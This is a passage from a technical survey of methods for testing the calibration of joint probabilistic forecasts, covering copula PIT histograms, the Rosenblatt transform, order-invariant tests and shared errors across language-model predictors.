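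Later work has used epistemic neural networks to choose batches of molecules to test (*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, 2025) and texts to label (*Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, 2025). *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet to represent uncertainty about the value of actions.

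### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares the joint forecasts of several methods on artificial problems. A random neural network with two inputs determines the true probabilities of two classes. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples, then predicts labels for single test inputs and for batches of ten. The loss is the method's log loss minus that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The testbed repeats this with new random networks, which is equivalent to drawing new coins.

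| Method | Loss on single inputs | Loss on batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (switches off random units) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop (fits a distribution over weights) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (generates weights from a random index) | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin MCMC (samples plausible networks) | 0.122 | 0.947 |

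No method significantly outperformed the plain network on single inputs. Ensembles, dropout and Bayes by backprop were among the most popular ways to represent uncertainty, but they only matched the plain network on batches too. The other three methods did clearly better on batches. The two kinds of ensemble differ only in that one adds prior functions, which are fixed random networks like the one in the epinet. These functions helped most when training data were scarce.

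The second theorem gives only a weak guarantee at these loss levels. The ideal forecaster's loss is at most 0.947, so the plain network's D is at least 0.42, and the theorem guarantees at best that its decisions come within 0.92 of the optimum. Osband and colleagues therefore also tested decisions directly. They left out Langevin MCMC, which needed far too much computation for this test. Each of the other methods repeatedly chose among 1,000 options with unknown average rewards and learned from the results. After 50,000 choices, the total reward a method had missed was strongly correlated with its joint loss on the testbed, but not significantly correlated with its marginal loss.

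Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, use a bag of coins with different, unknown biases to explain why the test needed a change before it could work on realistic inputs. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and each toss uses a random one, a batch of ten tosses repeats a coin only about 4% of the time, so a forecaster who understands that tosses of the same coin are linked scores almost the same as one who ignores the link. Their solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and fills the batch with repeats of them. Repeating just one input wouldn't be enough, because a forecaster who wrongly believed that all coins had the same bias would get a perfect score.

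They then tried the same seven methods on ten real data sets, from flower measurements to small images. The methods again did not differ significantly on single inputs but differed greatly on batches, and their joint losses correlated at 0.94 with those on the artificial problems. All the experiments used small networks, and the real data sets did not include language modelling.

### Shared errors in language models

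More recent work on language models suggests that disagreement within an ensemble reveals only part of the epistemic uncertainty, because all its members can lack the same knowledge. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls the part revealed by disagreement "visible" and the rest "invisible", and finds that the visible share grows with model size.

Several 2026 studies compare different models' answers to the same questions. This differs from measuring the joint loss of one model over many questions, but the dependence has a similar source, since an unknown fact or a misleading question can affect every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to one question varied independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and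 0.03. But the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 when extreme values were given less weight. Combining models reduced their bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.65, compared with 2.8 to 3.9 if their errors had been independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Such a figure reflects more than shared mistakes. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 50% chance, both will miss by 50 points in the same direction whether or not it happens.

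For yes-or-no errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate, both are wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 9.8% of the time when ρ is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, partly through simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing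 a more accurate second model can therefore matter more than choosing one from a different family. They also cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

Different models do not always make the same errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations from Pali by four models and found 150 passages where at least one of the translations it judged had a major error. In 132 of these passages, only one model made such an error, and in none did all four. But the study judged only translations that an initial screen had flagged, so it may have missed errors in other translations of the same passages.

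Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, asked eight language-model classifiers whether chatbot responses were unsafe, 100 times for each of 20 prompts. Within a prompt, correlations between two classifiers' answers were between −0.10 and 0.15, and a test rejected joint independence at the 5% level for only one prompt, the number expected by chance. Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69. Khalaf and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers finding the same prompts difficult, though accurate classifiers would also agree because some responses are unsafe and others aren't.

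Someone who knew each classifier's answer probabilities for a prompt could thus treat the eight answers as independent. Without those probabilities, one answer is evidence about the prompt and hence about the other answers. Khalaf and colleagues used this idea to build a forecasting model that assigns each prompt to one of up to eight hidden types and treats answers as independent given the type and the text. Each observed answer changes the type probabilities, which changes the forecasts for the remaining classifiers.

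They tested it on new prompts from seven tasks, without giving it the correct labels. On six tasks, the correlations it implied between answers and between errors were on average within 4% of the measured ones. On the smallest task, a set of reasoning questions, it recovered 83% to 85% of them. Its estimates of each classifier's accuracy were off by 1.2 percentage points or less on average for five tasks, and by 3.6 points on the reasoning questions. Gorbett and colleagues' formula can predict how often any two classifiers err together from accurate error rates and correlations, but these don't determine how often all the classifiers err together.

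## The copula probability integral transform

Checking several outputs together requires a statistic that uses the whole vector of outcomes, such as the joint CDF evaluated at those outcomes. With two outputs, this is H(Y₁, Y₂), the forecast probability that both are at or below their observed values. As the first section mentioned, these values are generally not uniform even when the forecasts are perfect, so their histogram need not be flat.

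Suppose a forecaster correctly treats two outputs as independent. Their PIT values U and V are then independent and uniform, and the joint CDF at the outcome is the product UV. If U = u, the product is at most w whenever V ≤ w/u. This is certain if u ≤ w and has probability w/u otherwise. Averaging over u gives

P(UV ≤ w) = w + ∫ (w/u) du = w − w ln w

where the integral runs from w to 1. At w = 0.1 the result is 0.33, so a third of the values are at most 0.1, although the forecast is exactly right. An analyst who read the histogram like an ordinary PIT histogram would conclude that the forecasts were too high.

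With one output, a CDF value below 0.1 means that the outcome was low. With two, it may only mean that one of them was. An outcome at the 99th percentile of one output and the 5th percentile of the other has a joint CDF of about 0.05. The distortion grows quickly with the number of outputs:

| Number of independent outputs | Chance that the joint CDF is at most 0.1 | Median of the joint CDF |
|---|---|---|
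| 1 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.009 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00006 |

### The Kendall distribution

The joint CDF at the outcome is still a single number, and the forecast implies a distribution for it. Statisticians call this the Kendall distribution:

K(w) = P(H(X) ≤ w), when X follows H

By Sklar's formula, H(X) equals the copula evaluated at the PIT values of X, so K depends only on the copula. For two independent outputs, K(w) = w − w ln w. If two outputs always rise and fall together, H(X) is their shared PIT value and K(w) = w. If they always move in opposite directions, H(X) is always 0. For any two outputs, the average of H(X) is (1 + τ)/4, where τ is Kendall's tau.

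Genest and Rivest (2001), in *On the multivariate probability integral transformation*, give a general formula for K with two outputs. It is simplest for Archimedean copulas, a family in which one function of a single variable determines the whole copula. For the Gumbel copula, a member of this family that allows only positive dependence,

K(w) = w − (1 − τ) w ln w

With τ = 0.5, values of at most 0.1 occur 21.5% of the time. *Multivariate Archimedean Copulas* extends the Kendall distribution, K, to more than two outputs. Outside a few special cases such as these, K has no closed form, and the analyst has to estimate it by simulation.

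### Building the copula PIT

Ziegel and Gneiting use the Kendall distribution to correct the joint CDF. Their copula PIT takes two steps. The analyst first evaluates the forecast's joint CDF at the outcome, then evaluates K at the result:

Z = K(H(Y))

Suppose a forecaster treats two benchmark scores as independent, and the scores turn out to have PIT values of 0.6 and 0.5. Their joint CDF value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Under this forecast, K(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.66, so 66% of outcomes would have a joint CDF value of 0.3 or less, and the copula PIT is 0.66. If K jumps at the observed value, the analyst draws the copula PIT at random from within the jump, as with the randomised PIT. With a single output, the copula PIT is the ordinary PIT.

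Ziegel and Gneiting prove that if a forecast is ideal relative to some body of information, its copula PIT is uniform. The proof reduces to the case of one output. Given the information, Y follows H, so the number H(Y) has CDF K, and applying K to H(Y) gives a uniform value. As with the ordinary PIT, analysts can therefore pool cases with different forecasts.

This argument requires only that outcomes follow H among the cases that received the forecast H, so it also covers auto-calibrated forecasts. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, prefer to see uniformity as a testable consequence of auto-calibration rather than a separate kind of calibration.

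A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence gets a copula PIT histogram that is not flat. In the extreme case, two outputs always rise and fall together, and the forecaster has the correct marginals. Both PIT values then equal a uniform number U, and the forecaster's joint CDF at the outcome is U². About 14% of the copula PIT values fall in the lowest tenth and 23% in the highest, although each output's own histogram is flat.

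### What changes the result and what doesn't

Reordering the outputs doesn't change the distribution of the copula PIT, and neither does applying the same strictly increasing transformation to an output and its forecast. An analyst can therefore combine a benchmark score in percent with a running time in seconds without choosing a common scale. Transformations that mix the outputs can change the distribution, for example replacing the north and east components of wind with components along two diagonal axes.

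H(Y) is the forecast copula evaluated at the PIT values of the individual outputs. If the marginals are calibrated, each of those values is uniform, so only an error in the forecast dependence can make the copula PIT non-uniform. Miscalibrated marginals can also produce a sloping or U-shaped copula PIT histogram. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) therefore recommends checking the PIT of every output as well as the copula PIT.

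### Directional versions

The joint CDF at the observed outcome gives the forecast probability that every output is lower than observed. If two outputs are plotted with the first on the horizontal axis, this is the probability of the region south-west of the outcome. Ziegel and Gneiting point out that an analyst could use another quadrant. The north-east version uses the probability that both outputs are higher than observed. The south-east version uses the probability that the first is higher and the second lower, and the north-west version uses the reverse. Each version has its own Kendall distribution, and the same theorem applies to all of them.

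The choice of version can greatly change the histogram. In the example of two outputs that always move together, the north-east version gives the same 14% and 23% as the ordinary one. For the south-east version, the forecaster who assumes independence gives the region a probability of (1 − U)U, which can't exceed 0.25. Since K(0.25) is 0.60, the copula PIT never exceeds 0.60, so the top 40% of the histogram is empty.

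Five outputs have 32 such directions and ten have 1,024. Ziegel and Gneiting suggest that an analyst could search for the direction with the least uniform histogram, but with so many directions, some histograms will look uneven by chance.

### Eight forecasters

Ziegel and Gneiting's simulation with two outputs, mentioned earlier for one forecaster with a wrong copula, included eight forecasters in all. In each case two random numbers between 0 and 1, B₁ and B₂, determine the true distribution. The outputs are normal, with a Gumbel copula. All the forecasters know B₁ and B₂, but each has a different combination of correct and wrong components:

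| Component | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the first output | 2 − B₁ | 0.8 (2 − B₁) |
| Variance of the second output | 1/B₂ | 0.8/B₂ |
| Kendall's tau | (B₁ + B₂)/2 | 0.6 (B₁ + B₂)/2 |

These errors are moderate. The wrong mean is too low by 0.34 on average, about a third of the output's standard deviation, and the wrong variance makes the second output's standard deviation 11% too small.

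Across 4,000 cases, the ordinary copula PIT histogram showed errors in the marginals as well as in the copula. Biased forecasts gave sloping histograms, and forecasts with too little spread gave U-shaped ones, as with a single output. So the copula PIT alone can't identify whether the marginals or the copula are wrong.

On a second sample of 4,000 cases, Ziegel and Gneiting plotted each output's PIT histogram next to the directional copula PIT histograms. The copula PIT histograms mostly repeated features of the individual ones when the copula was correct, but had shapes that the individual ones did not necessarily share when it was wrong. They offer this as a rule of thumb for finding the source of an error.

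They also propose a second check, later named Kendall calibration, which compares the overall distribution of H(Y) with the average of the Kendall distributions. It revealed the same errors but was harder to interpret.

### Models that only generate draws

Many models have no formula for H. They can only generate random vectors from the forecast, as a weather model does when it simulates tomorrow's weather many times. The analyst can then estimate the copula PIT in four steps:

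1. Generate n vectors from the forecast.
2. For each vector, compute the share of the n vectors that are no higher than it on every output, counting the vector itself. The distribution of these shares estimates K.
3. Compute the share of the n vectors that are no higher than the outcome on every output. This estimates H(y).
4. Find the proportion of the shares from step 2 that are no larger than the share from step 3. If some are exactly equal, choose a random value across the jump.

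The estimate of K generally converges to the true K as n grows, but with small samples the copula PIT is often exactly 0. Every vector counts itself in step 2, so its share is at least 1/n. The outcome isn't one of the n vectors, so its share can be 0, which makes its copula PIT 0. For a perfect forecast of two independent outputs, this happens in 0.7% of cases with 1,000 draws and in 31% with eight.

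The multivariate rank histogram, which Gneiting and four co-authors introduced in 2008, avoids this by treating the outcome like the draws. Suppose a model draws three pairs of benchmark scores, (60, 70), (65, 62) and (72, 75), and the actual scores are (68, 72). The analyst pools all four pairs and counts, for each pair, how many pairs are no higher on either benchmark, including itself. The counts are 1, 1 and 4 for the draws and 3 for the outcome. The outcome has the third-lowest count, so its rank is 3. If counts are equal, the analyst breaks the tie at random. When the outcome and the draws come from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely.

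With many draws, this histogram and the copula PIT histogram tend to look nearly identical. Ziegel and Gneiting prefer the copula PIT when the forecast has a formula, because reducing the forecast to a few draws discards information and adds noise.

### Wind over the Pacific Northwest

Ziegel and Gneiting also compared three real 48-hour forecasts of the two components of surface wind over the North American Pacific Northwest, using 19,282 pairs of forecasts and observations from 2008. One forecast was the raw output of a weather model run eight times with different starting conditions or physics. The other two used a statistical correction called EMOS, which turns the eight runs into a joint normal distribution. One kept the estimated correlation between the components, and the other set it to zero.

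The raw forecast had U-shaped histograms for each component, the multivariate rank and the copula PIT. With only eight runs, the copula PIT histogram would have some excess at its ends even if the runs were perfect draws. The multivariate rank histogram doesn't have this flaw, and it also indicated too little spread.

The two corrected forecasts had the same marginals, so their PIT histograms for each component were identical. These histograms showed that both forecasts were slightly too spread out. The rank and copula PIT histograms were both more uniform for the forecast that kept the correlation, and the copula PIT showed the difference much more clearly.

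Because the marginals are identical, the difference must come from the correlation. The precision with which the histograms measure this difference is harder to judge. The data average at least 53 pairs per day, and forecasts for the same day probably share errors, so the data contain less information than 19,282 independent cases would.

### Many outputs

When there are many outputs, one random vector is rarely lower than another on all of them. With 15 independent outputs, the chance is 1 in 32,768. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, tested the multivariate rank histogram on independent outputs, with 19 draws per forecast and a forecast standard deviation either half or twice the true one. With five outputs, only the upper half of the ranks showed a problem, and with 15 the histogram was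 close to flat despite these errors.

The reason is that almost all the ranks were random. The 19 draws and the outcome form 380 ordered pairs of vectors, so in about 99% of cases no vector is lower than another on all 15 outputs. Every vector then has a count of 1, and the random tie-break determines the outcome's rank. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that larger samples did not solve the problem. It would take more than 30,000 draws to get, on average, one that is lower than the outcome on all 15 outputs.

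With fewer outputs, smaller errors can still go undetected. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, simulated ten correlated outputs with a variance of 1 and forecasts that gave them a variance of 0.85 or 1.25. The multivariate rank histogram was insensitive to these errors, even with 10,000 cases. They left the histogram out of their next experiment, which had 900 outputs, because it would have been flat whatever the forecast.

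Ziegel and Gneiting had more success with 50 outputs. All the marginals were correct, and every pair of outputs had the same Kendall's tau, 0.5 on average. The true copula was a Frank copula, which has no tail dependence. One wrong forecast used a Frank copula with 80% of the true tau. Another had the right tau but used a Joe copula, under which extreme high values tend to occur together. Both errors were hard to detect in 4,000 cases using rank histograms based on eight draws, but the copula PIT histograms were non-uniform for both.

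This example favours the copula PIT in two ways. Frank and Joe copulas are Archimedean, so the Kendall distribution has an exact formula. The outputs also have strong positive dependence, so one vector is much more often lower than another on every output.

Knüppel and colleagues argue that tests based on the copula PIT have low power, because even with a moderate number of outputs, H(Y) is often so close to zero that good and bad forecasts are hard to tell apart. They did not include the copula PIT in their simulations.

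The Kendall distribution rescales H(Y), so small values aren't a problem in themselves. In the 15-output example with half the true standard deviation, an analyst who knew the forecast's formula could calculate the copula PIT exactly, and more than 70% of its values would fall below 0.1. But small values of H(Y) are hard to estimate from draws. For ten independent outputs, the median of H(Y) is 0.00006, so 1,000 draws will usually include none that are lower than the outcome on every output. Knüppel and colleagues note that modern forecasting methods increasingly provide only draws, so their objection applies to many of the systems that most need a joint check.

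One way around this is to check small groups of outputs, and Ziegel and Gneiting suggest plotting copula PIT histograms for a range of such groups. Five benchmarks give only ten pairs, but the 133 that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected would give 8,778. Checking pairs can also miss errors that involve three or more outputs at once.

### Wrong forecasts with flat histograms

Even an exact copula PIT reduces each case to one number, so an incorrect joint forecast can have a perfectly flat histogram. Errors in different cases may cancel, as they do for the unfocused forecaster. They can also cancel when every case has the same forecast and the same true distribution. Suppose a forecaster treats two outputs as independent, but the chances for the second output actually depend on the first:

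| First output | Second in its lowest third | Second in its middle third | Second in its top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lowest third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| In its middle third | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| In its top third | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose the PIT values are spread evenly within each of the nine combinations. Each column adds up to 1, so both outputs have uniform PIT values. The copula PIT is also uniform. The forecaster's joint CDF is the product uv, which doesn't change when u and v are swapped. Each combination that is twice as common as forecast, such as lowest and middle, is the mirror image of one that never occurs, such as middle and lowest. The product therefore has the same distribution as it would under independence.

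Someone who relied on this forecast could still make a serious mistake. After seeing the first output land in its lowest third, they would give the second output a one-in-three chance of landing in its top third, when the true chance is zero.

*Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) likewise warns that "uniformity alone does not establish joint calibration" when discussing another one-number check, which uses the outcome's distance from the forecast mean. Laajil and colleagues treat the joint CDF as one of many functions that can reduce a vector to a number, each sensitive to different errors.

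In the example, changing the direction is enough to expose the error. The north-east version is flat too, for the same reason as the ordinary one. But in the south-east version, a correct forecast would have about 6% of its values above 0.94, and this forecast has none. In the north-west version, it has twice as many values above 0.94 as it should.

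## Transforming the outputs in sequence, each given the ones before

The copula PIT reduces each case to one number, while the Rosenblatt transform keeps as many numbers as there are outputs. The analyst takes the ordinary PIT of the first output. The next value is the PIT of the second output under its forecast distribution given the first output's observed value, and the third is conditional on the first two:

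Z₁ = F₁(Y₁), Z₂ = F₂(Y₂ | Y₁), Z₃ = F₃(Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂), …

These values are called conditional PITs. Suppose a forecaster predicts two benchmark scores with a joint normal distribution. Each score has mean 70 and standard deviation 5, and their correlation is 0.6. The model then scores 76 on the first benchmark and 70 on the second. The first PIT is 0.885, as in the earlier example. For jointly normal outputs with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the second output given the first is normal with

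mean m₂ + ρ(σ₂/σ₁)(y₁ − m₁) and standard deviation σ₂√(1 − ρ²)

Here, the conditional mean is 73.6 and the conditional standard deviation is 4. The second score, 70, is 0.9 standard deviations below that mean, so Z₂ is 0.184. Taken alone, a score of 70 would have a PIT of 0.5, but it is low for a model that scored 76 on a related benchmark.

If the joint forecast is right, the conditional PITs are uniform and independent. For any given value of Y₁, F₂(· | Y₁) is the correct distribution of Y₂, so Z₂ is uniform by the usual argument. This holds for every value of Y₁, so Z₂ is independent of Z₁. The same reasoning applies to each later output.

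Conversely, if every case has the same continuous forecast and the conditional PITs are uniform and independent, the joint forecast is right. When forecasts differ between cases, errors can still cancel, as they do for the unfocused forecaster.

*Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (Rosenblatt, 1952) proposed the method for testing whether a sample of vectors came from a stated distribution. With one output, if the hypothesis is true, the largest gap between the stated CDF and the observed one has the same sampling distribution for every continuous distribution, so one table of critical values is enough. With several outputs, the gap's sampling distribution depends on the stated distribution. The transform solves this by turning every such hypothesis into the same one, that the transformed vectors are uniform on a cube.

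Forecasters first applied the idea to time series, treating the outcomes as a vector ordered by time. Frühwirth-Schnatter (1996) describes how Smith (1985), following Dawid, took the PIT of each observation given all the earlier ones and converted it to a standard normal score. In 1998, Diebold and colleagues proved that these PIT values are independent and uniform if every forecast is right, and sketched the extension to several outputs per period. Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1999), in *Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation And Calibration In Financial Risk Management*, developed this extension and applied it to exchange rates to check forecasts of how currencies move together, including correlations that change over time.

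### Two ways to get a correlation wrong

Suppose two standard normal outputs have a correlation of 0.6, but the forecaster assumes they are independent. The forecast for the second output then ignores the first, so its conditional PIT is the same as its ordinary PIT, and both PIT histograms are flat. The error is visible only in the joint distribution of Z₁ and Z₂, which have a correlation of 0.58, or 0.60 after conversion to normal scores.

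Now suppose the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.6 and the outputs are in fact independent. After seeing the first output, y₁, the forecaster expects the second to be near 0.6y₁, with a standard deviation of 0.8. In fact it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The normal score of Z₂ is (Y₂ − 0.6Y₁)/0.8, which has variance

(1 + 0.36)/0.64 = 2.125

instead of 1. The histogram of Z₂ is therefore U-shaped, and about 26% of outcomes fall outside the central 90% interval. An analyst might conclude that the forecaster was overconfident about the second output, but the forecast of that output alone is exactly right.

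| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Z₂ outside the central 90% | Correlation between the normal scores of Z₁ and Z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 7% | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 26% | −0.51 |

If the true correlation is ρ and the forecast correlation is r, the variance of the second normal score is (1 − 2rρ + r²)/(1 − r²). It equals 1 when r = ρ, but also when r = 0. Histograms alone therefore do not reveal the error of a forecaster who has multiplied the marginals together (r = 0), so an analyst must test independence as well as uniformity.

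Checking whether Z₁ and Z₂ are independent takes more than computing their correlation. The last section described a wrong forecast whose copula PIT histogram was flat. The forecast treated the outputs as independent, but the second output's distribution depended on whether the first output fell in the lower, middle or upper third of its range. Because the forecast assumed independence, Z₁ and Z₂ are the ordinary PIT values. Their correlation is exactly zero, even though they are dependent. Diebold and colleagues look for dependence over time by also correlating the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the PIT values' deviations from their mean. In this example, even the squared deviations of Z₁ and Z₂ are uncorrelated.

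Rosenblatt's paper suggests dividing the cube into equal cells and counting the outcomes in each, and this check would work here. With three divisions per output and 90 cases, a correct forecast would put about ten cases in each of the nine cells. This forecast would instead leave three cells empty and put about 20 cases in each of three others. But three divisions per output give 243 cells for five outputs and 59,049 for ten.

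### The order of the outputs

The analyst could equally have started with the second benchmark. Its score of 70 has a PIT of 0.5. Given that score, the forecast for the first benchmark has mean 70 and standard deviation 4, so the score of 76 has a conditional PIT of 0.933. The same forecast and outcome give 0.885 and 0.184 in one order, and 0.5 and 0.933 in the other.

Either order is valid because a correct forecast gives independent uniform values in both, but a test can reach different conclusions depending on the order. Clements and Smith (2000) proposed multiplying the conditional PITs and testing the product. In the example, the product is 0.163 in one order and 0.467 in the other. Applying the distribution function for the product of two independent uniform values, w − w ln w, corrects these to 0.46 and 0.82.

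Five outputs can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Rosenblatt anticipated the objection that an experimenter might try every order and report the most convenient result. He replied that this can happen whenever several tests are available. Diebold and colleagues saw the many orders as an advantage because they provide "a wealth of information" for evaluating the forecasts.

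Dovern and Manner (2020), in *Order-invariant tests for proper calibration of multivariate density forecasts*, measured how much an analyst could exploit the choice of order. They simulated correct forecasts and tested them at the 5% level, so an honest analyst would reject about one in 20. An analyst who picked the least favourable order each time would reject about 10% of correct forecasts with two outputs and more than half with six. Picking the most favourable order made rejection very rare, and with tests based on products it was very rare even when the forecasts were wrong.

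The problem also appeared in real data. Dovern and Manner tested forecasts of weekly returns on five national stock indices, using all 120 possible orders of the indices. One test pools all the conditional PITs and checks whether they are uniform. For one model's forecasts for 2011–2014, its p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the forecasts were right) ranged from 0.001 to 0.817. Depending on the order, an analyst could have reported strong evidence against the model or none.

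Fixing the order in advance prevents this kind of selection, and an order is easy to justify when the outputs occur one after another. Benchmarks have no such order, though, so two analysts who each fixed an order in advance could still disagree if they chose different orders.

### Tests that give the same result in any order

Dovern and Manner's solution starts from the squares of the normal scores. In the benchmark example, the normal scores are 1.2 and −0.9 in one order and 0 and 1.5 in the other, and their squares sum to 2.25 in both. For any joint normal forecast, this sum is the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, adjusted for the forecast's spreads and correlations, so the order doesn't matter. If the forecast is right, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are outputs. With two outputs, the CDF of that distribution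 at 2.25 is 1 − e^(−2.25/2) = 0.68, which serves as a single PIT for the case.

For other joint distributions, the sum can still depend on the order. Dovern and Manner therefore propose two sums that never do:

- The first includes each output's conditional PIT given every possible subset of the other outputs. In the example it is 1.2² + 0² + 1.5² + 0.9² = 4.5. For d outputs it has d × 2^(d−1) terms, which is 80 for five outputs and more than 10 million for twenty.
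- The second includes only each output's conditional PIT given all the others, so it has d terms. In the example it is 1.5² + 0.9² = 3.06.

The terms in these sums are generally not independent, so the sums don't follow a chi-squared distribution. The analyst can instead draw many vectors from the forecast, compute the sum for each, and find the share of simulated sums below the observed one. If the forecast is right, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

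Dovern and Manner compared the tests on 200 simulated cases in which every pair of outputs had a true correlation of 0.4 and a forecast correlation of 0.5. The table shows how often each test detected the error. The centred product is a variant by Ko and Park (2013), who subtract 0.5 from each conditional PIT before multiplying.

| Test statistic | Two outputs | Four outputs | Six outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
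| Pooled conditional PITs | 10.0% | 37.7% | 70.6% |
| Product | 6.3% | 11.4% | 18.7% |
| Centred product | 24.4% | 19.9% | 32.7% |
| Sum of squares, one order | 10.6% | 42.9% | 76.2% |
| Sum of squares, every subset | 10.5% | 51.3% | 85.6% |
| Sum of squares, each given all others | 23.5% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

With six outputs, the new tests were clearly better than the older ones. With two outputs, every test detected the error in less than a quarter of the samples, and the centred product did slightly better than any of the new tests. The new tests had a larger advantage when the outcomes had heavier tails than the forecast. With four outputs and only 50 cases, they detected the heavier tails 39% to 48% of the time, compared with at most 18% for the older tests.

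Squaring discards the signs of the normal scores, which can hide a serious error. Suppose two outputs are each standard normal, with independent magnitudes but always the same sign. Their squares are distributed exactly as if the outputs were independent. A forecaster who assumes independence would therefore do as well as a perfect forecaster on all three sum-of-squares tests, even though the outputs have a correlation of 0.64. A scatter plot of Z₁ against Z₂ would show the error, because two of its four quadrants would be empty.

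### Obtaining the conditional distributions

The transform also requires the forecast distribution of each output given the outputs before it. Knüppel and colleagues, who propose an alternative based on scoring rules, object that this essentially requires a formula for the joint forecast, and note that Dovern and Manner's tests solve only the problem of order. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* also considers the approach limited because many complex models don't readily provide the transform.

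If a model only generates draws, the analyst can try to estimate the conditional distributions from them. Dovern and Manner did this for quarterly forecasts of US unemployment, inflation and interest rates, by smoothing 5,000 draws per forecast. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the two order-invariant tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.16, which is little evidence of miscalibration. When they replaced each forecast with a normal distribution that had the same means, variances and correlations, the p-values fell to 0.001 or less. A crude approximation to the conditional distributions can therefore make the tests reject a forecast that they would otherwise pass.

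Smoothing also becomes impractical as the number of outputs grows. Suppose an analyst keeps only the draws in which each earlier output is among the 10% of its simulated values closest to the observed value. If the outputs are independent, conditioning on two of them leaves about 50 of 5,000 draws, conditioning on three leaves about five, and conditioning on nine would almost certainly leave none.

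Some models, including language models, avoid this problem because they generate outputs one after another, each from a distribution that depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a language model predicts two-digit benchmark scores digit by digit. The analyst gives it the true first score and reads off its probabilities for the digits of the second score. Suppose it assigns a 25% chance to a first digit below 6, a 35% chance to a 6, and, after a 6, a 40% chance to a second digit of 2 or less. The forecast probability that the second score is 62 or less is then 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.39. Because the scores are whole numbers, the analyst would randomise each conditional PIT in the usual way.

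Normalizing flows, which turn random noise into an outcome through an invertible function, can also supply the conditional distributions. In an autoregressive flow, each output depends on its own noise value and the earlier outputs. Running the flow backwards from an observed outcome recovers the noise values. If the noise is standard normal and each output increases with its own noise value, applying Φ to the recovered values gives the conditional PITs. *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* instead uses a flow to learn a correction from the outputs' separate PIT values.

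Other models, such as the weather model FGN, generate all the outputs together, so they don't provide the distribution of one output given another.

When a model generates outputs in sequence, changing the order could change the forecast as well as the test. A language model, for example, may give a different joint forecast if it predicts the same scores in a different order. To use an order-invariant test, the analyst should therefore keep the model's original order and compute the other conditional distributions from the resulting joint forecast.

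This is manageable for the sum in which each output is conditional on all the others. The analyst varies one score over its possible values, holds the others at their observed values, and rescales the joint probabilities to add up to 1. For ten benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, this takes about 1,000 joint probabilities per case, or about a million if the analyst also simulates 1,000 vectors to find the distribution of the sum.

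## Checking the joint forecast through chosen summaries

The Rosenblatt transform needs conditional distributions that are often unavailable, and the copula PIT is hard to estimate from draws when there are many outputs. Another approach needs only draws from the joint forecast. The analyst chooses a summary that reduces the whole vector to one number, such as its mean or its largest element, and checks the forecast of that number with an ordinary PIT. Statisticians call this summary a pre-rank function because they apply it before ranking.

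Many earlier researchers looked for a single summary that kept as much information as possible. Allen and colleagues argue that almost any function can serve as a summary, so forecasters should choose functions whose histograms they can interpret.

### The procedure

For each past case, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Draw M vectors from the joint forecast.
2. Compute the summary for each draw and for the actual outcome.
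3. Record the outcome's rank among these M + 1 numbers, breaking ties at random.

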